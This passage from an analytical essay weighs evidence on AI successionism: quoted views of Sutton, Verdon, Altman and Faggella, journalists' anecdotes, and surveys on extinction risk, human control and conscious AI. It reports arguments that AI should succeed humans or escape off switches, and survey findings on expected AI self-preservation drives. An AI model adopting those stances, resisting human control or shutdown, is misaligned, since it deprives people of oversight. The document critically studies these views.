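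Altman made a clearer statement five weeks later. In *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control" and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. By November, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he was saying that this requirement should constrain AI progress. His forecast has changed more than his wishes. In 2017 he wrote as though only humanity's self-destruction could prevent superhuman AI, but in 2026 he treated its arrival as something people could set conditions on. He has never said that he wants humans to fade away, and a person could consistently hope to merge with machines and to keep control of them. A company's published plan is written for customers and governments,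 so it is better evidence of what Altman is willing to defend than of what he privately believes.

Guillaume Verdon's line about having no allegiance to the "biological substrate" comes from notes he published as Beff Jezos in July 2022. In them, he describes only parts of the movement, himself included, as "post-humanists". He argues that intelligence will have to move out of biological bodies to reach the stars, and that working directly on this is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow. Verdon clearly wants digital life, but he doesn't say in the notes what should happen to the humans who stay behind.

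In December 2023, Guillaume Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that humans would most likely augment themselves with AI, and that he expected these augmented people to coexist with AI not tied to biology. In 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he argued that humans who never change will gradually become unfit and die out, while those who change quickly will lose their resemblance to what they were trying to preserve. He expected people to alter their genes, merge with machines and be joined by wholly synthetic minds. He said he was "at peace" with this, though he hoped for a symbiosis in which neither side was a parasite.

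Verdon also told Manifold that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character". He had seen that social media rewards extremes, so he took the position furthest from the prevailing worry about AI. His posts are therefore poor evidence of his beliefs, and his long interviews are somewhat better evidence. One reader of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained in the comments that a lot of the post was about what one of Verdon's opponents thought Verdon believed.

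| Speaker | What he expects | What he would accept | What he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | AI will succeed humans | The end of humanity, if it were holding the universe back | AI that grows up without an off switch |
| Thiel | No forecast in the exchange | Radical changes to human bodies and minds | Survival of the human race |
| Altman in 2017 | Machines will surpass unaided humans | Many forms of merging | A successful merge |
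| Altman in 2026 | AI will do much of the work of AI research | Slower development when needed | Humans in control |
| Verdon | Augmented humans and synthetic minds | Every path, including humans dying out | More intelligence in the universe, preferably through symbiosis |
| Faggella | Moral importance will pass beyond humans | The end of human rule | A worthy successor in charge |

Torres would class most of the men in this table as pro-extinctionists, because the futures they describe could all end without *Homo sapiens*. That grouping is fair if the question is whether our species survives in its present form, but it is a poor guide to who would resist a takeover. Torres's list of pro-extinctionists also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once said that he would sacrifice humanity if this were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that cared about each other and were having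 fun. Yet Yudkowsky is among the best-known campaigners against building superintelligence, because he expects the kind that people are likely to build to kill everyone.

### What reporters heard

Sigal Samuel, who covered Faggella's symposium for Vox, could attend only if she agreed to name nobody except the keynote speakers. At the event, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, Faggella described humanity as a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and asked whether it was the best torch available. The audience applauded loudly, and a couple of dozen people then went to a hotel balcony for drinks. A biologist there said he wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then take charge of its own evolution and ours. He added that only a select group of people would make it through. The AI company researcher who was content for humans to die out was also there,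 sitting beside Samuel.

Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence is that people from leading AI companies and policy think tanks attended Faggella's symposium on worthy successors, and that prominent investors have praised e/acc. But a symposium on that subject is likely to attract successionists, so their attendance is weak evidence that the view is common elsewhere. Faggella himself told the former congressman Brad Carson that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. If Faggella was right, successionism was very much a minority view outside the symposium.

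The investors' support for e/acc is also weak evidence that they want AI to succeed humanity. Samuel notes that Marc Andreessen called e/acc thinkers his "patron saints" and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put the label in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Yet Andreessen writes in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that people will always be "the masters of technology", which contradicts successionism. Tan may share only the movement's dislike of regulation.

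Jasmine Sun, a journalist who studies the AI industry's subcultures, came across similar views at a less selective gathering. She told Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 about a man at a conference workshop. Everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans once AI could do all their work. He was more worried that "the monkeys are still running the show". By "monkeys" he meant humans, and he didn't want them to remain in charge of governments and companies. He thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving.

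Another influential person told Sun on a walk that people without jobs might spend their days in virtual reality headsets, watching entertainment that AI tailored to them. They would enjoy themselves but have no power over society. When Sun asked whether anyone wanted such a world, the man said he was far more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. This is closer to boredom with humanity than to a belief that AI should replace it. Both men described a future in which AI takes over from humans, and Sun calls such attitudes "successionist-lite".

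Sun also conducted long off-the-record interviews with researchers at the leading labs, some friends and some strangers. She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them had no idea, and said there might not be many jobs left. Because she asked everyone the same question, she can say roughly how common that answer was among the people she interviewed. The two remarks about AI in charge came up in casual conversation, so they don't show how common that view is. Sun doesn't think it is common in the labs.

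Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that the number of believers was small but that they were "positioned in stations of great influence". According to Landymore, Lanier had heard AI researchers complain that a "mind virus" made people favour humans over AI. In another interview, which Torres quotes, Lanier said he met many AI workers who thought it would be good to wipe people out. Both statements about numbers could be true, since a well-connected person can meet many members of a small group, but Lanier gave no figure in either.

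### How many people are they talking about?

The number of people on that hotel balcony doesn't show how common successionism is among AI researchers. Suppose that the leading AI companies employ 5,000 researchers between them. If only 1 per cent were successionists, there would still be 50, enough to fill the balcony twice, so it could look the same as if 40 per cent, or 2,000, were. Torres repeats Faggella's claim that an earlier symposium, held in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, drew researchers from all the top Western labs. That claim could also be true in either case, and it comes from Faggella, who hosted the event.

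Anonymity makes it even harder to count the people who hold this view. It encourages people to admit to an opinion that most of the public would find repugnant, so private remarks may be more honest than public ones. However, nobody else can ask the speaker what he meant. Readers also can't tell whether Samuel, Sun and Lanier heard from different people. The AI world is small, and two or three people could be the source of many of the anecdotes.

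People can also exaggerate their views in private. Sun describes a culture in which "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and founders gain status by promising to automate all human labour or help people cheat on everything. Someone in that culture who calls humans monkeys at a workshop may mean it or may be showing off. A reporter is also more likely to remember and repeat his remark than those of people who say they want their children to have a future, even if they far outnumber him.

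Some estimates of the view's popularity are much higher than Sun's or Lanier's. Torres writes in the 2026 article on the merge that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley, from doomers to accelerationists, agrees that the future will be digital. *Why I am not a successionist* reports the impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they count different groups. Torres includes everyone who expects a digital future, even those who dread it. The essay's estimate covers people who would accept an ideal successor, which is much easier to accept than whatever the labs produce next. Lanier counts only people who think humans should get out of the way now, and his number is the smallest.

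This evidence supports the claim that some people in AI would accept or welcome replacement. Sutton and Faggella have said so under their own names, and journalists working separately have heard similar views. The evidence that such people are powerful is thinner. Sutton, Faggella and Verdon don't run frontier AI companies, and Altman, who does, publicly supports human control. The claim about "stations of great influence" therefore depends mostly on people whom the reporters can't name. Sun's description of her sources as prominent deserves some weight because she knows who they are, but outsiders can't check what decisions they make or whether their views affect those decisions.

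### Who wants AI to slow down

People who want a successor don't have to want it soon. Of the men in the table, Verdon is the most hostile to regulation, and most of his reasons have little to do with replacing humans. In his 2022 notes, he argues that governments rely on crude models of a society too chaotic to predict, and that their rules suppress the variety from which better technologies emerge. He told Lex Fridman that the market would supply the necessary caution, because nobody puts money into things that harm them. Fridman objected that buyers are often misinformed or manipulated, and Verdon replied that this was why free speech mattered. Free speech doesn't help much if a company and its customers both profit from an AI system that puts everybody else at risk.

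Verdon most fears that a few companies and a government will jointly control AI and use it to dominate everyone else. In *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), a December interview with Reason, he discussed a "Second Amendment for AI", which he later told Manifold would protect access to AI computing power much as the US Constitution protects the right to bear arms. By 2026 his opposition to central control had softened a little, and he could imagine some regulation if it was as simple as a central bank setting one number. But he thought that "no regulation is best" until people understood the technology better. He also dismissed a joint pause by the United States and China, saying that both would secretly carry on because there was too much to gain.

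A firm believer in human control could agree with nearly all of this, but Verdon's hopes for digital life matter at one point. In his notes, he tells readers not to worry about a superintelligence that feels nothing, because conscious minds will outcompete "zombie" ones. If that were true, competition would produce a successor worth having, and there would be less reason for caution. He infers it from his general theory of evolution and thermodynamics, without evidence that consciousness gives an AI an advantage.

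Faggella seems more open to slowing down. His podcast covers how people should define and create a worthy successor, but it also has a series on governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In one episode, The Trajectory's *Connor Leahy*, the AI safety campaigner discusses "slamming the brakes" on the race to build AGI. Faggella also invited Carson to his symposium, so he evidently likes to argue with opponents, and hosting Leahy doesn't mean he agrees with him. But it suggests he regards the speed of development as a separate question from whether a successor would be good.

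Sutton objects to controlling AI once it exists. His comparison of AI with children gives no reason to oppose a pause, because a parent who wouldn't want an off switch for a child could still wait a few years before having the child. His belief that we should not resist succession does give a reason, at least if a pause is a form of resistance. But a pause intended to produce better successors would delay succession without opposing it, and he said nothing to Price that rules out such a pause.

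Altman has the most explicit position in favour of slowing down. *The Merge* ended by calling for worldwide coordination, but didn't say on what. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up. In the same document, they set OpenAI the goal of building an automated AI researcher, predict that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, and argue that safety research needs this help. A critic could reply that automating research is also the quickest way to make a slowdown necessary. If Torres is right to call Altman a pro-extinctionist, at least one pro-extinctionist publicly supports a way of slowing AI down.

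### Does the idea comfort the people who build AI?

Jan Kulveit's explanation for the spread of successionism starts with a conflict in the minds of AI developers. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, but most developers know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours might not stay under our control, and they are working to create such minds. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* adds other sources of distress, including sadness about becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe and fear of ending up on the wrong side of history. Developers have also grown up with the idea that technology makes life better. Believing that AI is our rightful heir relieves all of these tensions at once, because developers can then see themselves as heroes, on the right side of history, building a good future.

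Other beliefs can relieve the same distress, as Kulveit acknowledges. Engineers can tell themselves that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, that they have to work at a lab to make it safe, or that the risk is small. Kulveit expects successionism to be less common than these beliefs, and Sun's interviews fit that expectation. The researchers she interviewed admitted the dangers but kept building AI, mostly out of optimism, a belief that nobody can stop technology, and a wish to secure their own position before a "permanent underclass" formed. A smaller group preferred to see AI in charge. However, this is weak evidence for Kulveit's explanation, because almost any belief that lets a person keep a well-paid job can look like a way of relieving distress.

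Kulveit also makes the testable prediction that the pressure should be strongest on people closest to AGI development, both in time and socially. If so, successionism should be more common among frontier developers than among people who know as much about AI but work elsewhere. It should be more common still among developers who think the danger is great, and they should tend to adopt it after taking the job. Neither Samuel nor Sun reports when her sources arrived at their views, and a few conversations are not enough to compare these groups.

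The history of the idea suggests that it did not originate in distress. Samuel Butler wrote that machines would succeed us while he was living in New Zealand in the age of steam, long before there was any AI to feel guilty about. Neither Shiller nor Faggella builds AI. Kulveit reasonably answers that new ideologies usually recombine old ideas, so the question is why this one is finding an audience now.

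Verdon told Manifold that he was fighting a "memetic war for real estate in people's minds", because public opinion shapes policy. By his account, he could post a hundred short provocations a day, and they spread much further than one careful argument. On this account, e/acc grew because Verdon was good at social media and many people were already tired of warnings about AI. Kulveit allows that some ideologies are deliberate propaganda, but thinks they more often emerge from many people's small variations on existing ideas.

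Chatbots may also help to spread such views. Kulveit argues that an AI persona which claims to be conscious, or forms an emotional bond with its user, can persuade people to give it time and attention. Companies counter this by training their assistants to seem harmless and content to serve. Chatbots may therefore spread a milder message about partnership between humans and AI, or about AI's moral status. If chatbots turned out to be an important route, successionism could spread among lonely users who have no guilt about building AI.

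Some of the behaviour reporters describe looks more like sincere belief than a search for comfort. In the interview Torres quotes, Lanier said that some people in AI don't want a "bio baby" because they fear it would attach them to the biological world. Giving up children is a large sacrifice to make just to feel better about one's job. The laboratory employee who spoke to Ruxandra Teslo had become resigned to rule by AI. That may be a relief, but he didn't see himself as a hero.

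Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, and hopes that people who understand its appeal will be less likely to fall for it. An engineer has reason to re-examine a belief that conveniently makes him a hero, as does a critic who believes he is one of the few people to have noticed a plot against humanity. But proving that every successionist in Silicon Valley was rationalising would not refute Shiller's argument.

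## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

No one seems to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they would accept AI replacing humanity. Pollsters have instead asked them how likely extinction is, when developers should build AGI and how people should treat a conscious AI, which bear on succession only indirectly. People quote figures of 5 or 10 per cent for the share of AI professionals who would accept human extinction, but these are one researcher's estimates.

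### Predicting extinction and minding it

The best-known forecasts come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. A typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much in three years.

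The 5 per cent is a median, the middle answer when the researchers' estimates are ranked from lowest to highest. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, a commentary on results from 2022, explains that this does not mean 5 per cent of researchers expect disaster. Nearly half of the 2022 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

These estimates don't measure whether a respondent would object to human extinction. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and he quarrelled with Larry Page because Musk wanted humans to survive. A successionist who looked at the same evidence could give the same estimate and accept the outcome. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who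 puts it at effectively zero. Yampolskiy means his estimate as a warning, but someone who thought of AI as humanity's child could give the same figure and be happy about it. Someone who agreed with LeCun that extinction won't happen might still think it would be acceptable if it did.

The 2022 questions gave respondents no way to say they would welcome extinction, because extinction was classed as an extremely bad outcome. Respondents divided a total probability of 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and on average gave 24 per cent to the best and 14 per cent to the worst.

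Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the questions mentioned extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Her reply is reasonable for a survey about danger, but van Erven's objection would be much more serious in a survey about succession, because a researcher might dread a massacre but not mind if people gradually stopped having children.

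University College London polled an even larger group, 4,260 AI researchers, in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes it as a survey of how researchers expect AI to affect society. The larger sample makes the estimates of their expectations more precise, but it doesn't show what they want to happen.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

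Field came closer to measuring preferences by asking 111 experts when people should build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The choices were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship, about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16 per cent worked in industry. Only 9 per cent, or ten people at most, were safety researchers, too few for their average answers to mean much.

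The experts also rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 35 per cent of the experts agreed that people can always turn AIs off, 51 per cent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, and 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

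Both clusters describe what AI will be like, so neither is a successionist camp. Richard Sutton and Eliezer Yudkowsky would probably both deny that future AIs will be mere tools, but they would disagree about whether anyone should stop AI from taking over, which Field didn't ask.

Field's results give a reason not to assume that people who want AGI soon are successionists. The experts who wanted AGI sooner tended to think they could control it. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. So an engineer who wants AGI soon may simply expect to stay in charge. Successionists would not expect that, but a sample of 111 might include only a handful of them, too few to affect the averages.

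Many experts in both clusters believed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", meaning beings whose welfare matters in its own right. Overall, about 57 per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed, and their answers had little connection with their other beliefs. Many experts therefore accept a premise of the welfare argument for replacement, but they would need several more to reach Derek Shiller's conclusion.

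Field suspects that experts who dismiss the risks often do so because they don't know the safety literature. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. The difference could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also had each expert read one of four passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that information alone would bring the two sides together.

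### What researchers would allow a conscious AI

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers and the US public the same questions in May 2024. They emailed a random selection of people who had published in leading AI venues in 2022, and 582 of the 9,407 who received the invitation took part (6.2 per cent). The email said only that the survey concerned AI, so an interest in machine consciousness can't explain who opened the survey, though it could have affected who finished it. The public sample was 825 adults from the online platform Prolific, chosen to match the US population by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

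In the survey, subjective experience meant being able to perceive and feel things, such as pain, from one's own point of view. The median researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that an AI with this ability already existed, 25 per cent that one would exist by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The public's medians were similar, at 5, 30 and 60 per cent.

The two groups disagreed more about what to do. The table gives the percentage in each group who somewhat or strongly agreed with statements about AI that has subjective experience. About 230 to 390 people in each group rated each statement, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

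| Statement about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| It should be free to act and not be under others' control | 29% | 33% |
| Developers should actively try to build it | 41% | 27% |
| Developers should never build it | 17% | 41% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% | 85% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% | 66% |
| Governments should ban it | 15% | 31% |
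| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |

The statement about freedom is the closest thing in these surveys to a question about human control. 29 per cent of researchers would give up control over a conscious AI, and 57 per cent disagreed with doing so. But someone can support freeing an AI without wanting to put it in charge, so the 29 per cent can't be used to estimate how many researchers are successionists. The researchers were also no keener on AI freedom than the public was. The two groups differed much more over whether anyone should create such an AI.

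Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. 98 per cent agreed that it should protect humans, with four out of 520 disagreeing, and 46 per cent agreed that it should protect AI with subjective experience. This is good evidence that contempt for humans is rare among people who publish AI research. It is weaker evidence that successionism is rare among them, because Shiller, who rules out killing and coercion, could also agree that human welfare deserves protection.

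The support for safeguards is also ambiguous. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the statement didn't specify the risks or who faced them. Researchers could agree with it because they wanted to protect people from a conscious AI or because they wanted to protect the AI from people. An experiment could have separated these motives by telling half the respondents that humans were in danger and the other half that the AI was, but everyone who rated this statement saw the same wording. The 17-point gap therefore shows that the public is more cautious, but not whom it wants to protect.

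A larger problem is that about 78 per cent of the researchers worked in universities. The survey included 94 people who worked in industry, but not necessarily at companies building frontier AI. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying frontier developers separately. If successionism is concentrated in a few companies, as some reporters suggest, a survey of academics could miss it almost entirely.

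### What specialists in digital minds expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Only two participants worked in industry. Caviola and Saad recruited many of the participants through research groups and professional contacts, and warn that the sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

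The median participant gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20 per cent chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. The biased recruitment may not have distorted the 2050 estimate much, since the median AI researcher in the broader survey also gave a 50 per cent chance of a conscious AI by then.

Shiller's argument depends on digital minds being both possible and happy, and the specialists were much less sure that they would be happy. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was then that within five years digital minds could together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans, meaning that they could feel as much happiness or suffering. The participants disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good overall, though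 they leaned slightly towards yes. Optimists thought that developers would design the minds to be happy, or that the minds could modify themselves to be happier. Pessimists expected developers to neglect the minds' welfare, users to mistreat them and training itself to be painful.

Most participants also doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years. The welfare case for replacing humanity is strongest for such minds. If the specialists are right, there may be few of them to hand resources to for some time.

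Caviola and Saad also asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad. Opinions were mixed but slightly favourable. Supporters said it would give society time to prepare and might help AI safety indirectly. Opponents feared that it would delay protective measures, or that people would create the first digital minds later, when more was at stake. Many of these reasons have nothing to do with keeping humans in charge. For example, a participant could support the moratorium for the sake of the digital minds, so that their creators would know how to treat them.

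### Where the 5 and 10 per cent come from

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, repeats two estimates by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, of how many AI professionals would accept human extinction. Critch thinks about 5 per cent believe that AI will be fitter for survival than humans, so humanity should embrace this and go extinct as most species do. He thinks about 10 per cent are comfortable with extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better off without humans.

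AI Frontiers gives no sample, question or method for either figure, so they are only as reliable as one well-connected person's judgement. The figures describe groups with different reasons for accepting replacement, so merging them into a claim that "5 to 10 per cent" accept it misrepresents them as the low and high ends of a single estimate. The total would be 15 per cent if the groups don't overlap, and 10 per cent if the larger group includes everyone in the smaller one. Critch's 5 per cent, which is a share of people, is also easy to confuse with the unrelated 5 per cent chance of extinction in the 2023 survey.

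The commentary treats Critch's 10 per cent as utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being. But someone who isn't a utilitarian can also think AI will be morally superior, as Samuel Butler did, because it will be kinder or more honest. The commentary also claims that a large fraction of people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism. Its evidence is mostly senior staff's personal ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

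Other claims are vaguer. Truthdig quotes an academic paper that calls a sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers, but the article is discussing accelerationism and gives no number. Jaron Lanier's impression that there are few believers, and Jasmine Sun's that the view isn't common in the labs, aren't based on a count either.

Successionists may have good reason to hide their views. AI Frontiers describes Michael Druggan, an xAI employee who expressed such views on X. Shortly afterwards, he announced that he no longer worked there because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Colleagues who share his views would be unlikely to tell a pollster so unless they trusted the promise of anonymity.

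An anonymous survey could still test Critch's estimates fairly cheaply. With 582 respondents, as in Dreksler and colleagues' sample, it could distinguish a true figure of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent, provided that successionists were as likely as anyone else to reply. The first would normally produce a result between 3 and 7 per cent, and the second between 12 and 18 per cent. The question would have to specify whether the successor was conscious and whether humans died out by choice, since many people's answers would depend on both.

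## Surveys of the general public

Pollsters don't seem to have asked a representative sample of the public whether AI should succeed humanity. They have asked, mostly in the United States, whether anyone should build superintelligence or sentient AI, whether AI could end the human race, how much power it should have and how fast it should develop. Large majorities want humans to stay in control. The exact percentages are less reliable, because many respondents have never thought about the questions before, and small changes in wording can change the results a lot.

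### Superintelligence and sentient AI

In the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, researchers asked Americans whether sentient machines should exist. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) describes three rounds, with 1,232 adults in late 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 in May to July 2023. The researchers recruited people from commercial survey panels and balanced each sample to match the census. Respondents read that sentience meant being able to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

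In the last round, 63 per cent supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI. People were kinder to sentient AI when they imagined it existed. In the spring of 2023, 71 per cent agreed that it would deserve respect, and 38 per cent would give it legal rights, compared with 27 per cent for AI in general. So sentience made people more sympathetic to an AI but did not make them want one built. Derek Shiller's welfare argument depends on people also wanting sentient AI to be built.

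Merging with machines was no more popular. In the spring round, 66 per cent supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 68 per cent a ban on robot-human hybrids. Transhumanists who present merging as a friendlier alternative to replacement would therefore meet about as much resistance. However, support for all five proposed bans on sentience-related technologies fell between 61 and 73 per cent, which may reflect a general unease about strange technology more than a separate judgement on each proposal.

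Other results also suggest that these opinions are loosely held. Support for banning sentient AI was 61.5 per cent in the spring and 69.5 per cent a few weeks later, when more of the surrounding questions concerned risks to humans. A year later, Dreksler and colleagues asked about a government ban on AI with subjective experience, which is nearly the same thing, and found the public divided. The average answer was −0.13 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the median was neutral. The response options probably explain part of the difference. Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral midpoint, whereas the scale that Anthis and colleagues describe goes directly from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree", with "no opinion" listed separately at the end.

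The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, asked a more useful question because it let people attach a condition. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

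The institute released the poll alongside a public call for a prohibition. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre says the institute had asked humanity about smarter-than-human AI and "they think it's unacceptable". That overstates the result, since more people chose conditional approval than outright rejection. But the condition was that the AI must stay under human control, and such an AI can't take humanity's place, so 64 per cent of respondents rejected the kind that could.

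Few respondents expected the future they wanted. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that very few thought superhuman AI would never arrive, and that half expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

### Using AI and obeying it

The poll most favourable to rule by AI is Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), a survey of 1,496 likely US voters under 40 from 31 October to 2 November 2025. Among respondents, 41 per cent would support taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control the majority of public policy decisions, while 49 per cent were opposed. Support was 36 per cent for letting an AI determine individuals' rights and 35 per cent for giving one control of the world's largest militaries.

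Each of these questions began with a reason to say yes. In the first, the reason was that many Americans are unhappy with their politicians; in the second, that many are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court; and in the third, that wars continue to rage. None mentioned any risks. An angry voter could have said yes to the first question mainly to complain about Congress. That question also didn't specify whether voters could take the power back, so someone who assumed they could wasn't agreeing to a permanent handover.

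People seem much less willing to let AI decide when the decision is specific. The polling firm Public First found that 37 per cent were comfortable with AI detecting welfare fraud and 28 per cent with AI marking homework, but only 14 per cent with AI choosing how to spend government money and 13 per cent with AI deciding whom to hire. Spending public money is a large part of what lawmakers do. The two polls sampled different people, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14 and 41 per cent.

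Large majorities support human control of AI when pollsters ask about it directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People who want stricter rules have long used the institute's polling, and the appealing phrase "guaranteed off switch" may have increased support. Few of those voters had probably heard Richard Sutton's objection to off switches, and some might have hesitated if they had.

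The popularity of AI products is poor evidence that the public would accept a handover, because people can use AI without agreeing to let it govern them. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, nearly three-quarters would let AI help at least a little with everyday tasks, but about six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Pew Research Center's *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities* (2025) found that many people wanted AI to help forecast the weather and develop medicines, but majorities didn't want it advising anyone about faith in God or judging whether two people could fall in love.

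### Fear of extinction

Estimates of how many Americans fear that AI will destroy humanity range from about a sixth to about three-quarters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a lower one from a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a poll for Politico that divided the risk into levels. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument.

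| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AIMS | May–July 2023 | 1,099 adults | Agreement that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 48% agree |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |
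| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |

(The Quinnipiac sample size comes from the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.)

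These results can be reconciled, because someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction could tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely. The 73 per cent therefore shows how many people are worried, and the lower figures are better evidence of how many expect extinction.

It isn't clear how much the worry affects voters. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. These voters may still care about the risk, despite the headline's claim that they "don't care". With only two choices, some might pick rent and health care because those problems are more immediate. Others may think there is nothing they can do.

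People also worry more about other outcomes than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. That fear is close to Samuel Butler's warning about people who can no longer do without their machines. When Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents. A voter who mainly fears what criminals or governments will do with AI might support strict rules without having any view on whether AI should replace humanity.

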